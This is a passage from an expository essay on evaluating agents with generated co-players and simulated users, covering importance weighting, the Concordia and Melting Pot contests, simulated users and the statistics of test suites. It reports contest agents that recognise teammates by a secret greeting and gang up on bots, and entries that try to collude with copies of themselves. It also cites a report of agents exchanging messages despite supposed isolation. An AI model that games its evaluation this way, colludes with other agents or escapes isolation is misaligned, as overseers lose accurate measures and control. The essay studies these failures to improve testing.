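$$\sum_x p(x)f(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The tester can therefore run $n$ drives with the altered traffic, give each crash the weight $w=p(x)/q(x)$, add up the weights and divide by $n$. On average, this gives the natural crash rate, provided the test can produce every situation that leads to a crash on real roads.

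Take an invented car that crashes only when another vehicle cuts in sharply in front of it. This happens on 1 drive in 10,000 and causes a crash 1 time in 10, so the true crash rate is 1 in 100,000. The tester runs 1,000 drives and puts a cut-in into half of them. About 50 of those 500 drives will end in a crash. Cut-ins have a natural probability of 0.0001 and a probability of 0.5 in the test, so each crash has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. The estimated crash rate is

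$$\frac{50\times0.0002}{1{,}000}=0.00001,$$

or 1 in 100,000, which is correct.

The number of crashes will vary by chance. The variance of this estimate is about

$$\frac{0.05\times0.0002^2-0.00001^2}{1{,}000}=1.9\times10^{-12},$$

so its typical error is about 14% of the true rate. With ordinary traffic, the variance after $n$ drives is about $0.00001/n$. Matching the precision of the weighted test would take about 5.3 million drives, because the tester would have to wait for roughly 50 crashes to occur naturally.

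This calculation depends on the assumption that sharp cut-ins happen on 1 drive in 10,000. If they actually happen on 1 drive in 1,000, the test will produce the same 50 crashes, but the correct weight is 0.002 and the true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester's estimate would be ten times too low, and running more test drives would reduce its random error without correcting this bias.

Estimating the natural frequency takes many recordings of ordinary traffic. If cut-ins happen on 1 drive in 10,000, a record of 10,000 drives has a 37% chance of containing none. A million drives would contain about 100, enough to estimate the frequency to within about 10%. The saving arises partly because any car can make these recordings, without having to crash, and the developer can reuse them for each new version of the tested car.

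The weights also have to reflect how each situation unfolds. Suppose nine cut-ins in ten are gentle and never cause a crash, while the tenth is so tight that it always does. An adversary trained to cause crashes would learn to make only tight cut-ins, and all 500 drives with a cut-in would end in a crash. With the weight of 0.0002, the estimated rate would be 1 in 10,000, ten times too high. Tight cut-ins happen naturally on only 1 drive in 100,000, so the correct weight is 0.00002, which again gives the right crash rate of 1 in 100,000.

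With traffic that acts over many steps, the weight is a product. Let $u_t$ be what the other vehicles do at step $t$ and $h_t$ everything that has happened before. The physics and the tested car's own choices have the same probabilities in both kinds of traffic, given what has happened so far, so they cancel out and leave

$$w=\prod_t\frac{p(u_t\mid h_t)}{q(u_t\mid h_t)}.$$

If the test doubles the probability of the traffic's action at each of 20 steps, the weight of that drive is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Other drives in the same test may have weights thousands of times larger, so a few of them could determine the whole estimate. It is therefore better to leave the traffic natural most of the time and change it only at the moments that matter.

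An adversary trained only to cause crashes is usually a poor choice for this purpose. It tends to repeat its most effective maneuver, so it may never produce the other situations that cause crashes, and weighting can't recover failures that are missing from the test. Suppose the invented car also crashes on 1 ordinary drive in 100,000 because it misreads a road sign. The 500 test drives without a cut-in would have only a 0.5% chance of including such a crash, so the tester would almost certainly report a rate of about 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is twice that. A better reward for the test traffic would account for how likely a failure is as well as how bad it is, and the traffic would keep some chance of doing everything that real drivers do.

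Regret and the crash rate also measure different things. If a truck cuts in so suddenly that no driver could avoid a collision, the tested car's regret is zero, but the crash still counts towards the rate. A developer who wants to improve the car should look for situations with high regret, while a regulator deciding whether to allow it on the road would probably want both figures.

Weighting also assumes that the natural frequencies will stay the same after the test. This may be reasonable for traffic, although drivers could learn to cut in front of a car that always gives way. It is much less reasonable for games between rivals. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before they did. An estimate based on games up to 2022 would have put the rate of such defeats at almost zero. Once the method was public, other people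 used it to beat several of the best Go programs.

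## Does the method work for language-model agents?

Language-model agents read their observations and write their actions as text, often in conversation with customers or other programs. A co-player with a fixed policy is still part of such an agent's environment and can greatly affect its results. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested one agent, built on GPT-5.5, on τ-bench, a set of tasks in which an agent uses software tools to help a user. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people as users, 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading commercial language models in their place, and about 48% with two small models.

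The agent was the same throughout, so the difference came from the users. An evaluator who relied on one of the commercial models would have seen fewer than half of the failures that occurred with people.

### What carries over

Phan and colleagues write the simulated user's next message as

$$x_{t+1}\sim u(\cdot\mid c,H_t,y_t),$$

where $c$ is the user's situation, $H_t$ the conversation so far and $y_t$ the agent's latest reply. This is the fixed bot from Melting Pot in another form. The conversation acts as the bot's memory, and any part of $c$ that the agent cannot see acts as a hidden identity, like that of the unknown partner in Stag Hunt.

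The user $u$ stays fixed only if the model, its instructions and its settings all do. If a company updates a model it offers online, the co-players in a test that uses the model may change even though nobody has edited the test. An evaluator can avoid this by storing a copy of a model whose weights are public.

### Writing a co-player instead of training one

The Melting Pot designers trained a network and wrote a script to make a conditional cooperator for *Clean Up*. In a conversational scenario, a designer can instead instruct a language model to play a factory worker who will strike only if two colleagues promise to join. The designer still has to think of the behaviour and check that the character shows it, but does not have to train anything.

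Prompting a model to play a character avoids a large amount of initial training. The first stage of training for Phan and colleagues' simulated user took 32 processors about 4.8 days, or roughly 3,700 processor-hours, and used 21.2 million examples. However, a prompted character needs a capable model to write every message each time the test runs. A small trained model may need less compute to run, so the better choice depends partly on how often the evaluator will repeat the test.

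Prompted characters are also less consistent. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models gradually abandoned their instructions, in one case within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested reason is that the instruction carries less weight as the conversation grows. This could distort a test. If a merchant is told never to sell below three coins but stops following that instruction after ten rounds, an agent can get a bargain just by continuing to talk. A grim reciprocator in Melting Pot avoids this problem because its script records the betrayal. A designer could similarly use a short program to track promises and give the model a fresh instruction before each reply.

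Training can reduce drift too. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play a patient, a student and a chat partner. They based the reward on three measures of consistency, including whether each line fitted the character's description and agreed with earlier lines. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. *Point of Order* (2025), on simulated civic meetings, reports a smaller gain from fine-tuning (further training on examples). Fine-tuning reduced the average change in how recognisable a speaker was between early and late turns from 0.128 to 0.080, but it helped in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

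Descriptions are easy to write, but getting varied behaviour from them is harder. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that agents with distinct written profiles still converge on a narrow range of behaviour. A hundred descriptions may therefore produce far fewer than a hundred different tests. *Persona Generators* (2026) addresses this by optimising the program that writes the descriptions, so that the characters differ more from each other.

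Written instructions give a designer broad but imprecise control. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions produced exaggerated behaviour, to a degree that varied by model. For example, a model told to be impatient might complain in every message, when a real customer would complain once. With reinforcement learning, the designer can reward the right amount of a behaviour at the right moment, if someone or something can judge the amount and timing.

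### The Concordia contest

Trivedi and colleagues ended their account of the 2023 Melting Pot contest by announcing a successor for language-model agents. It took place in 2024 and used Concordia, software from Google DeepMind for simulating characters who speak and act in ordinary language. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe its five games:

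| Game | What the characters have to do |
|---|---|
| *Pub Coordination* | Agree with friends on a pub, although they have different favourites and a pub may close unexpectedly |
| *Haggling* | Settle on a price for fruit over several rounds |
| *Labor Collective Action* | Choose between striking for higher pay and continuing to earn wages |
| *State Formation* | Negotiate an alliance between two villages that face raiders, and satisfy their own villagers |
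| *Reality Show* | Talk to each other, then play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt |

A character can attempt any action it can put into words, and a program called the game master decides what happens. In Melting Pot, ordinary code does this job. A game master that relies on a language model is less predictable. An agent might also do well by wording its actions to get favourable rulings rather than by dealing well with other characters.

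The organisers designed the background characters themselves, basing them on common human behaviour such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. They do not describe using reinforcement learning to create them. As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

Every entry used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so richer teams could not win by using a better one. Entrants wrote the code around the model. Smith and colleagues express an agent's policy as $\pi=\mathrm{LLM}(f(o))$, where the entrant's function $f$ turns an observation $o$ into the text that the model receives. The function could keep a memory, do calculations or prompt the model to reason about other characters' motives first. Each agent also had to play characters with different life histories, which the entrants did not know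 in advance.

During the two-month development phase, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score. The final evaluation used 14 scenarios the teams had not seen. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent.

The organisers rescaled each score so that 0 and 1 were the lowest and highest values theoretically possible in the scenario. This avoids a problem with Melting Pot, where the scale depends on how well an exploiter has learned. However, the theoretical maximum may be out of reach with some co-players. The average score was 0.426. In one scenario the average approached 0.9, but in most it was below 0.5. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent".

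Smith and colleagues labelled each game in advance with the skills it should require. The labels for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with an expected score 10 to 20 percentage points lower. But five games are too few to separate the effects of these skills. Every game except *Haggling* has the persuasion label, so agents may have found persuasion difficult, or they may have found *Haggling* easy for some other reason. Similarly, only *Reality Show* has the label for convention following.

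### When the entrants met each other

For the ranking, the organisers used Elo ratings, which come from chess and summarise wins and losses between pairs. On the usual scale, a player rated $d$ points higher than another should win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their contests. The best five entries and the baseline then played in a final round with each other:

| Agent | Rating with the organisers' characters | Rating in the final round |
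|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

MegaMind fell from first place to last in the final, but the five entries had been nearly tied before it. A gap of 26 points means that the first should beat the fifth only about 54% of the time. Three other ways of combining the final results put MegaMind fourth and the baseline last. Cgcal, an agent that looked for common ground with other characters while considering its own profit, won under all four methods. The test with the organisers' characters therefore separated the good entries from the baseline, but did not show which of them would do best with strong rivals.

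Some entrants tried to exploit the structure of the test. One agent looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and another tried to identify colluders and change its strategy when it found them. Neither tactic helped much, since the two agents came 20th and 23rd of 26, counting the baseline.

Several participants said their agents scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the entrants may have overfitted their agents to the public scenarios, which people can do without training a network, by repeatedly adjusting a prompt. But participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which disrupted their earlier comparisons and may explain some of the drop.

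The contest provides less evidence about language models in general. Gemma 2 sometimes produced text irrelevant to the situation, and entrants found that an agent's actions often did not match what it had said. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model as much as a poor approach to cooperation. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the same code might rank differently with one of them.

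### Training a difficult user

Language models trained to be helpful assistants tend to be unusually helpful when they simulate users. They explain what they want and answer every question. Phan and colleagues set out to make a simulated user with more human faults.

The model first learned to predict what a person would write next in a conversation with an assistant. It then trained on 2,155 conversations in which people had also recorded why they wrote a message and what they thought of the reply. From these, it learned to write a private thought before each public message, and the agent sees only the message.

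The third stage used reinforcement learning on 24 tasks. In one of them, the model plays a customer who talks to a support agent for up to eight turns. Two thirds of these conversations assign the customer one of 13 difficult behaviours, such as judging an answer by a standard it never mentioned, adding requirements after the agent has made progress, or refusing to clarify a request. The remaining third assign none. A judge scores how clearly the behaviour appears ($e$), whether it comes at suitable moments ($p$), how natural the conversation is ($n$) and whether it fits the facts of the case ($c$). The reward is

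$$r=\frac{2e+1.5p+n+0.5c}{5}.$$

The reward drops by half if the customer describes the assigned behaviour instead of showing it. The customer must also know any information it withholds, which helps keep the test fair.

This is a kind of pseudoreward. In Melting Pot, the software records whether a player has cleaned the river, but here another language model, GPT-5.5, has to judge whether a customer has been evasive. The weights also mean that, if each score runs from 0 to 1, a convincing customer who contradicts the case record can still earn 0.9.

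Phan and colleagues identified the 13 behaviours in the recorded conversations using a language model, which they gave a starting list of 16 behaviours to look for. Most of the final categories closely follow that list. The most common behaviour, at about 41% of cases, was judging by an unstated standard. Another was self-contradiction, which is a problem for methods that reward consistency, because a simulated user that never contradicts itself may be more reliable for testing than a real person but less realistic.

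### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Phan and colleagues scored how closely their trained model and commercial models matched records of real users, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. Their model scored 94.0, and the best commercial model scored 80.6. The commercial models matched users' stated characteristics almost perfectly but were much worse at matching how information comes out over a conversation. On that measure, the best commercial model overall scored 69.5 and the trained model scored 91.3. A prompted model can adopt the right age, job and problem but still explain the problem too readily.

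The agent's success rate is the more useful evidence for testing. The GPT-5.5 agent's success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with people for every trained simulator in the comparison, including those from other researchers, and differed by at least 14.9 points for every untrained one. Even matching success rates could hide different causes of failure, since an agent might fail with real users because they hid a preference and with simulated users because they were confusing. Checking this would require comparing the failures task by task.

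Phan and colleagues also used their simulated user to train new agents. With nine unfamiliar users, these agents scored better on average (29.54) than agents trained with GPT-5.5 (26.10). All nine users were simulated, so the result does not show that people would notice an improvement.

Wang and colleagues made human judgement part of their evaluation. They trained a smaller model to reply as a particular person would, given examples of what that person had written before. During training, a large language model compared each generated reply with the person's real one and gave a score $s$ from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning that the generated reply seemed more likely to be the real one. The reward was

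$$r=\frac{\min\{s,5\}-1}{6}.$$

A score of 4 gives a reward of 0.5, and any score from 5 to 7 gives about 0.67. Without this limit, the model had learned to write replies that the judge found more convincing than real people's.

In the human test, 360 participants saw pairs of replies, one real and one generated, and tried to pick the real one. For online forum comments, they chose the generated reply 41% of the time before reinforcement learning and 50% afterwards, the rate expected from guessing. This is good evidence that training made those replies harder to tell from real ones.

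The results for chat are harder to interpret. Participants chose the generated reply 49% of the time before reinforcement learning and 57% afterwards, with a margin of error of about five points. A perfect imitation should score 50%, though Wang and colleagues count the increase as an improvement. A simulator that people consistently prefer to the real person has probably learned to match their idea of a user, which the limit on the reward was supposed to prevent. Participants also judged only single replies, so the test does not show whether the simulator behaves realistically over a whole conversation.

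Some simulated users can also assess the agent. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes models that privately rate each reply they receive. Their ratings agree with human ratings better than prompted models' ratings do. This could help in tests where no software can check whether the agent succeeded. But any mistake in the simulated user's idea of good service would then affect both the conversation and the score.

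### Familiar game, unfamiliar co-player?

Developers of a Melting Pot agent can verify that it has trained in the game but never encountered the test's bots. A language-model agent may never have played the game, but its training text probably includes explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, descriptions of grim reciprocators and papers about Melting Pot itself.

General knowledge of this kind does not spoil a test. A person who has read about negotiation may negotiate better, and an agent that recognises a grim reciprocator from its behaviour has shown a useful skill. The language-model agent that Cross and colleagues tested on Melting Pot presumably used such knowledge when it guessed its opponents' strategies.

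An agent's knowledge of a familiar game is a problem when the agent relies on it instead of attending to the situation. Suppose a test keeps the story of the Prisoner's Dilemma and its payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator, but lowers the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 2. If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating now earns $3q$ on average and defecting earns $2q+(1-q)=1+q$, so cooperation is better whenever $q>1/2$. An agent that reads the payoffs and watches its partner will cooperate with a reliable one, but an agent that recognises the story may defect because that is the textbook answer. Comparing an agent's choices in the two versions would help show whether it is responding to the payoffs or to the story.

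Knowledge of the particular test is more damaging. Smith and colleagues have published Concordia's scenarios and evaluation code so that others can repeat their work. Gemma 2 came out before the contest, so it could not have learned from this material, but newer models may have, and an evaluator can't assume the 14 scenarios are new to them. An evaluator can easily write new characters, but if the same model plays both the agent and its co-players, the agent may predict them well because it would behave the same way. Agents acquire a similar familiarity in self-play.

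Between development and evaluation, Concordia's organisers changed the time and place of each story and the number of characters, as well as the co-players. These changes make memorised answers less useful, but a drop in score could then come from the new setting rather than the new co-players. An evaluator could separate the two effects by testing an agent with new co-players in an old setting and with old co-players in a new one.

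All of these tests assume that the designer knows who the co-players are, which is not always true. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files even though they were supposed to be isolated.

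## What can generated tests not show?

Even when designers know every co-player in a test, the agents under test can surprise them. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, contestants spent more than two months building agents to pass the tests, and several leading teams designed their agents to recognise one another. Their results are the best evidence of what a good score on a generated test can fail to show.

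### The 2023 contest

The contest was designed to measure cooperative intelligence, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page informally defines as an agent's ability to reach its own goals with many kinds of partners, in ways that also benefit the group. More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part. Each team had to supply agents for four games: *Clean Up*, *Allelopathic Harvest*, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma and *Territory: Rooms*. In *Territory: Rooms*, nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards by claiming walls. They can also break through walls and zap other players, which removes them from the game permanently.

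According to Trivedi and colleagues, 73 teams submitted agents during development, when they could inspect and practise with the bots in the 22 public scenarios. Of these, 23 went on to the final, where each team could enter up to three submissions and was scored on its best. The organisers ran most submissions for 80 episodes in each of the 51 held-out scenarios. Eight teams beat the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0*.

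Some of the eight had used reinforcement learning, often with extra rewards or recorded play to imitate, so training can produce agents that do well with unfamiliar bots. The winning team, however, wrote a separate set of rules by hand for each game, watched how the rules performed, and corrected the weak points one by one. Trivedi and colleagues think that trained agents might have had the advantage if the games had been harder for people to understand.

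### Telling friends from bots

In *Territory: Rooms*, each of the winner's agents begins by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. It treats a neighbour that does the same as a companion and any other neighbour as a bot. An agent can usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so two agents that meet later fire the beam as a greeting. A player that fires it more than eight times must be a bot, because an agent has only eight others to greet. The agents then look for chances to zap the bots.

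Other teams had the same idea. One wanted its agents to mark themselves in *Allelopathic Harvest* by turning blue, an unpopular colour. Its program mixed up blue and red, and the team found out only on the last day. Another team thought that the ideal agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate with its companions and defect against the bots. It could not find a way to distinguish companions from bots in the images, so it trained agents that always cooperated.

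The contest rules encouraged the secret greeting, because only the entrants' own returns counted and every place without a bot went to an agent from the same team. The greeting is a private convention, much like those that Hanabi agents learn in self-play. Testing with unfamiliar bots could not expose it, because the agents' teammates were also present and knew the greeting. A scenario with agents from two teams might have exposed it, since each team's agents would have mistaken the other's for bots.

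Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high returns often left the bots with low ones, especially among the hand-written entries. In one episode, two agents worked together to kill the only bot and then shared the territory. This was a success under the contest's scoring, although it is hard to reconcile with the foundation's definition of cooperative intelligence.

The top two teams also ranked highest because of a few games and did very badly in others. Of the eight teams whose abilities Trivedi and colleagues analysed, the winner was the weakest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, its agents collected defection tokens whenever they saw any and did not try to recognise their companions, so they must often have defected against each other.

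### What the organisers learned

Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between companions and bots, but they concluded that they should have planned for hand-written rules, which overfitted to the contest's objective more than the trained agents did. They would also have preferred to rank teams game by game, because under averaging, an entry that scores 2.5 in two games and 0 in the other two beats one that scores 1.2 in all four, by 1.25 to 1.2. Finally, they concluded that the contest should have used several measures of welfare, so that harming the bots would lower a team's score.

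They also suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones. The contest's host, AIcrowd, had told entrants that the practice scenarios came from the same distribution as the final ones. The final therefore tested agents much more on new examples of the kinds of partner their developers could prepare for than on new kinds of partner.

The organisers labelled each scenario with up to 16 demands, such as defence or flexibility, and compared each entry's scores across them to find out what it was good at. These profiles showed differences that the ranking did not. One team with low scores almost everywhere was the best of the eight at *Allelopathic Harvest*. The profiles also predicted scores that the organisers had held back, with a mean squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.042 when predicting from each entry's average. A machine-learning model that produces no profile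 had an error of 0.012, so the profiles miss a good deal of the information that helps predict scores.

*Beyond the high score* repeated the analysis with more entries and a different model. In this model, each entry has a base rate $\rho$ and an ability $\theta_j$ for each of seven demands, including reciprocity and following conventions. Its expected score in scenario $i$ is

$$\Lambda_i=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho+\delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big],$$

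where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 if it does not. The higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, meaning that they did better where none of the seven demands was present. Some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The paper concludes that the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

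The result about base rates fits what the organisers saw in the recordings, but the result about abilities is less secure because the formula can favour weak entries. Suppose two entries both average 0.50 in scenarios that require only reciprocity, while in scenarios with no demands one averages 0.70 and the other 0.48. Their base rates are then about 0.95 and 0.90. Since $\theta=0.50/\rho^6$, their reciprocity abilities are about 0.68 and 0.94, so the entry that did worse in the scenarios with no demands gets the higher ability.

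The labels were also too few and overlapped too much. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism always occurred in the same scenarios, as did teaching and sanctioning, so no analysis of these scores could show which one in each group caused an agent's difficulties.

### Behaviour that nobody imagined

The organisers did not foresee the secret greetings, and bot designers can also fail to foresee behaviours. A bot shows a behaviour only if somebody thought of it, or of rewards that lead to it, and training could produce it. A test suite can also miss whole areas. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their 2021 suite had no games about communication, the largest area of multi-agent research they left out. It also had no turn-based games.

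Designers can partly overcome the limits of training, as they did with the invisible tiles for the *Partnership* bots. An adversary can find behaviour that nobody imagined, although the harm it causes is only a lower bound on the worst case. Designers can also use facts about people to vary the partners they generate. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) generates partners by limiting their perception and movement to match human physiology. These partners behaved similarly to real players in the game but did not show the players' full variety.

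The same paper shows how much a score can depend on the way the partners were made. Agents trained with the constrained partners did as well as the strongest existing methods when paired with other trained agents. Their scores did not drop when the test partners came from a different procedure, while those of agents from two established methods did. A designer could check any suite in a similar way by producing a few bots with a second method and seeing whether the agents' ranking changes.

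### Bots and people

Leibo and colleagues suggest that an agent's effect on bots may indicate its effect on people, but all the co-players in the 2021 and 2022 Melting Pot papers and in the contest were programs. Most of the evidence on whether bots can stand in for people comes from cooperative games. The partners that Wang and colleagues generated with ZSC-Eval ranked five training methods in nearly the same order as people did. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered only two kitchens.

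An alternative is to train bots to imitate people. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) tests cooking agents with such a bot, but reports that the small amount and uneven quality of the recorded play limit what the bot can do. The paper therefore adds a test with skilled trained agents, which are more capable partners, though there is no reason to expect them to be more like people.

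More data helps. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, made test partners for Hanabi from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on a public website. They first trained a network to predict the human players' moves. Pure imitation copes badly with positions that are missing from the records, so they then trained the network further by self-play, with the loss

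$$\mathcal L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{imitation}}\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

The $\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}$ term rewards a high score, while the other term penalises the policy $\pi$ for moving away from the imitation policy. With $\lambda=0$, the bot could develop private conventions, and with $\lambda=1$ it would only imitate. A value in between gives a partner that plays in a human style but recovers better from unusual positions.

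All the recorded players followed the H-group conventions, a published collection of strategies. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players combine these strategies in different ways, so the bots are not all modelled on one style. But someone who has just learned the rules of Hanabi plays very differently. The researchers checked the bots by pairing them with imitation policies, testing how well they predicted human moves and comparing their style of play with that of the recorded players. No people played with the bots in these checks.

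Testing agents with real people is feasible, at least in short games. For *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds with cooking agents from every training method in the comparison. After every two rounds, they said which of the two partners they preferred. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports data from 119 people who played three four-minute rounds and were each paid $7 to $10, or about $1,200 at most in total. The larger difficulty is repeating such a test for every new agent, with comparable people each time.

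In that study, a new agent earned higher team scores than both of its rivals, but the paper reports that people rated its fluency and trustworthiness higher in comparison with only one of them. Ranking agents by team score may therefore give a different order from ranking them by how people rate them as partners. The researchers also slowed the agents to human speed. A test with only bots would not need this precaution, and the test might reward an agent for acting faster than any person could follow.

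Researchers can report these kinds of evidence side by side. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) gives separate results for trained partners, imitation bots and real people. It also reports how many times players block each other's way per delivery, which a high team score could conceal. In many games, we still don't know whether rankings from tests with agents match those from tests with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners* describes plans for a human study, partly to answer this question.

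In all these games the partners share a goal. In *Clean Up*, by contrast, a person who loses berries to a free rider may retaliate, even if it lowers their own score, or stop playing. Good agreement between bots and people in a kitchen game is therefore little evidence that they would agree in *Clean Up*.

### How many tests are 51 scenarios?

Even perfectly realistic bots would leave the problem of numbers. Suppose an agent passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester can rule out only failure rates above $p$, where

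$$(1-p)^n=0.05.$$

With $n=51$, $p$ is about 5.7%, so an agent that passed all the contest's held-out scenarios could still fail in about one in 18 similar situations.

Running more episodes doesn't solve this. Treating the 4,080 episodes as independent tests would lower the limit to 0.07%, but 80 episodes with the same bots mainly improve the estimate of how the agent does with those bots.

The 51 scenarios were not independent either. They came from four games, and some of them differed only in details such as the number of bots. An agent that cannot find its way to the river will fail in most *Clean Up* scenarios for the same reason. A standard approximation for grouped data is

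$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)r},$$

where $k$ is the average number of scenarios per game, here 12.75, and $r$ is the correlation between results in the same game.

| Correlation within a game ($r$) | Equivalent number of independent tests | Highest failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 33% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% |

The true correlation is unknown and probably differs between games. The scores are public, so researchers could estimate it.

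This weakens the case for getting as many scenarios as possible out of each game. If $r=0.5$, five scenarios in one game are equivalent to about 1.7 independent tests, and 18 are equivalent to about 1.9. The other 13 take little extra work because the game already exists, but they add very little to an estimate of the failure rate. A designer can do better by choosing bots that require different responses, which should lower $r$, or by adding a new game.

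The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations the agent will face. The designers instead chose them because they seemed interesting. Deliberate choice can cover a wider range of situations than random sampling, but the tester then cannot reliably estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from the number of passes.

### Partners that remember

A Melting Pot bot can respond to an agent within an episode, but it doesn't remember earlier episodes, whereas people who meet an agent repeatedly will learn its habits. For example, a Prisoner's Dilemma might give each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and give a lone defector 5. If each test episode is a single meeting with a bot that begins by cooperating, then over ten episodes an agent that always defects earns 50 and one that always cooperates earns 30. If the partner instead remembered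 the first defection and defected from then on, the defector would earn $5+9\times1=14$ and the cooperator would still earn 30, so the test would rank the agents in the wrong order.

Designers can reduce this problem by putting many meetings into one episode, as they do with the grim reciprocators. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) goes further and switches the partner's policy halfway through an episode to see whether the agent detects the change. But the switch comes at a fixed time regardless of what the agent has done, whereas a person would change in response to the agent's behavior.

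A test can also let the agent prepare. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) recommended giving an agent, before the test, ten games that its new teammates had played among themselves. This measures how well the agent can learn about its partners, but the partners still learn nothing lasting about the agent. Dizdarević and colleagues accept the same limit in their test and describe the adaptation as one-sided.

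A designer who wanted both sides to learn could let a bot keep training between episodes and restore the same saved version before testing each new agent, but would have to run the whole series many times.

### Familiar maps

Melting Pot tests how agents cope with new co-players, so Agapiou and colleagues let the agents practise on each map without limit. Agents can therefore come to depend on details of the map. The contest winner's *Clean Up* agents, for example, need a west wall to line up at. Another leading team's rules identified objects from the colours of pixels at fixed positions. Moving a wall or changing a colour could make such an agent fail even with co-players it handles well.

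*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Suárez, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that varied much more. Over 200 participants trained agents for tasks, maps and opponents the agents had never seen, and the best entry scored four times as high as the organisers' baseline. This kind of test is closer to ordinary use and harder to pass with rules for one map, but a low score could come from the task, the map or the opponents.

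A modest remedy for a suite like Melting Pot would be to run each scenario on both the original map and a mirrored one. Mirroring would not change the skills the game requires, so a large drop in score on the mirrored map would show that performance depends on the layout.

### Tests that anyone can practise on

Agapiou and colleagues let developers train agents in any way they like, except on the test scenarios. After the contest, the organisers planned to publish the 51 hidden scenarios as well. Keeping the bots out of training is now up to whoever uses the scenarios. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) keeps three official bots out of training in a two-player version of *Coop Mining*, but readers cannot easily check this.

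Training with the bots does not always help much. One of the contest's leading teams added the public bots to its training and saw no significant improvement, although technical problems slowed the training. The team also tried changing the scenario each episode, which made learning unstable. Other teams might succeed with more time.

It is safer to hide the bots, as Dizdarević and colleagues do by keeping their Hanabi partners on a server and letting each registered agent play 1,000 games with them. Developers must register the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to report only the best of many attempts. Developers also get 3,079 human games to learn from, while the rest of the records stay private.

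Developers who see enough scores can still draw wrong conclusions from scores alone. During the contest's ten-day practice phase, teams could make two submissions a day. If a team tried 20 equally good versions, and chance typically moved each score up or down by 0.05, the highest-scoring version would look about 0.09 better than it was. A final test with fresh episodes and new scenarios removes most of this error, so the 39 scenarios that no team had scored on before were the more trustworthy part of the final.

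### Do better algorithms make better tests?

Leibo and colleagues expect progress in learning algorithms to improve the suite. Such progress could address one of the limits, because some behaviour that could not be trained in 2021, such as skilled cooking without extra rewards, may become easy to train.

A better algorithm helps less with the other limits. The designer still has to decide which behaviour to ask for, and the bots may become more skilful without behaving more like humans. A better algorithm also improves the agents under test, and if bots and agents learn in the same way, they may share the same blind spots. KataGo trained through self-play against opponents as strong as itself, yet it never learned to avoid the trap that adversaries later found.

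Somebody also has to make better bots. For the contest, Trivedi and colleagues reused the original bots or made new ones in the same way, and researchers were still testing agents with official bots in 2026. Scores from new bots would not be comparable with old scores unless somebody retested the older agents. A designer could keep the old scenarios for comparison and report scores on the new ones separately.

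### Finding a weakness and ruling one out

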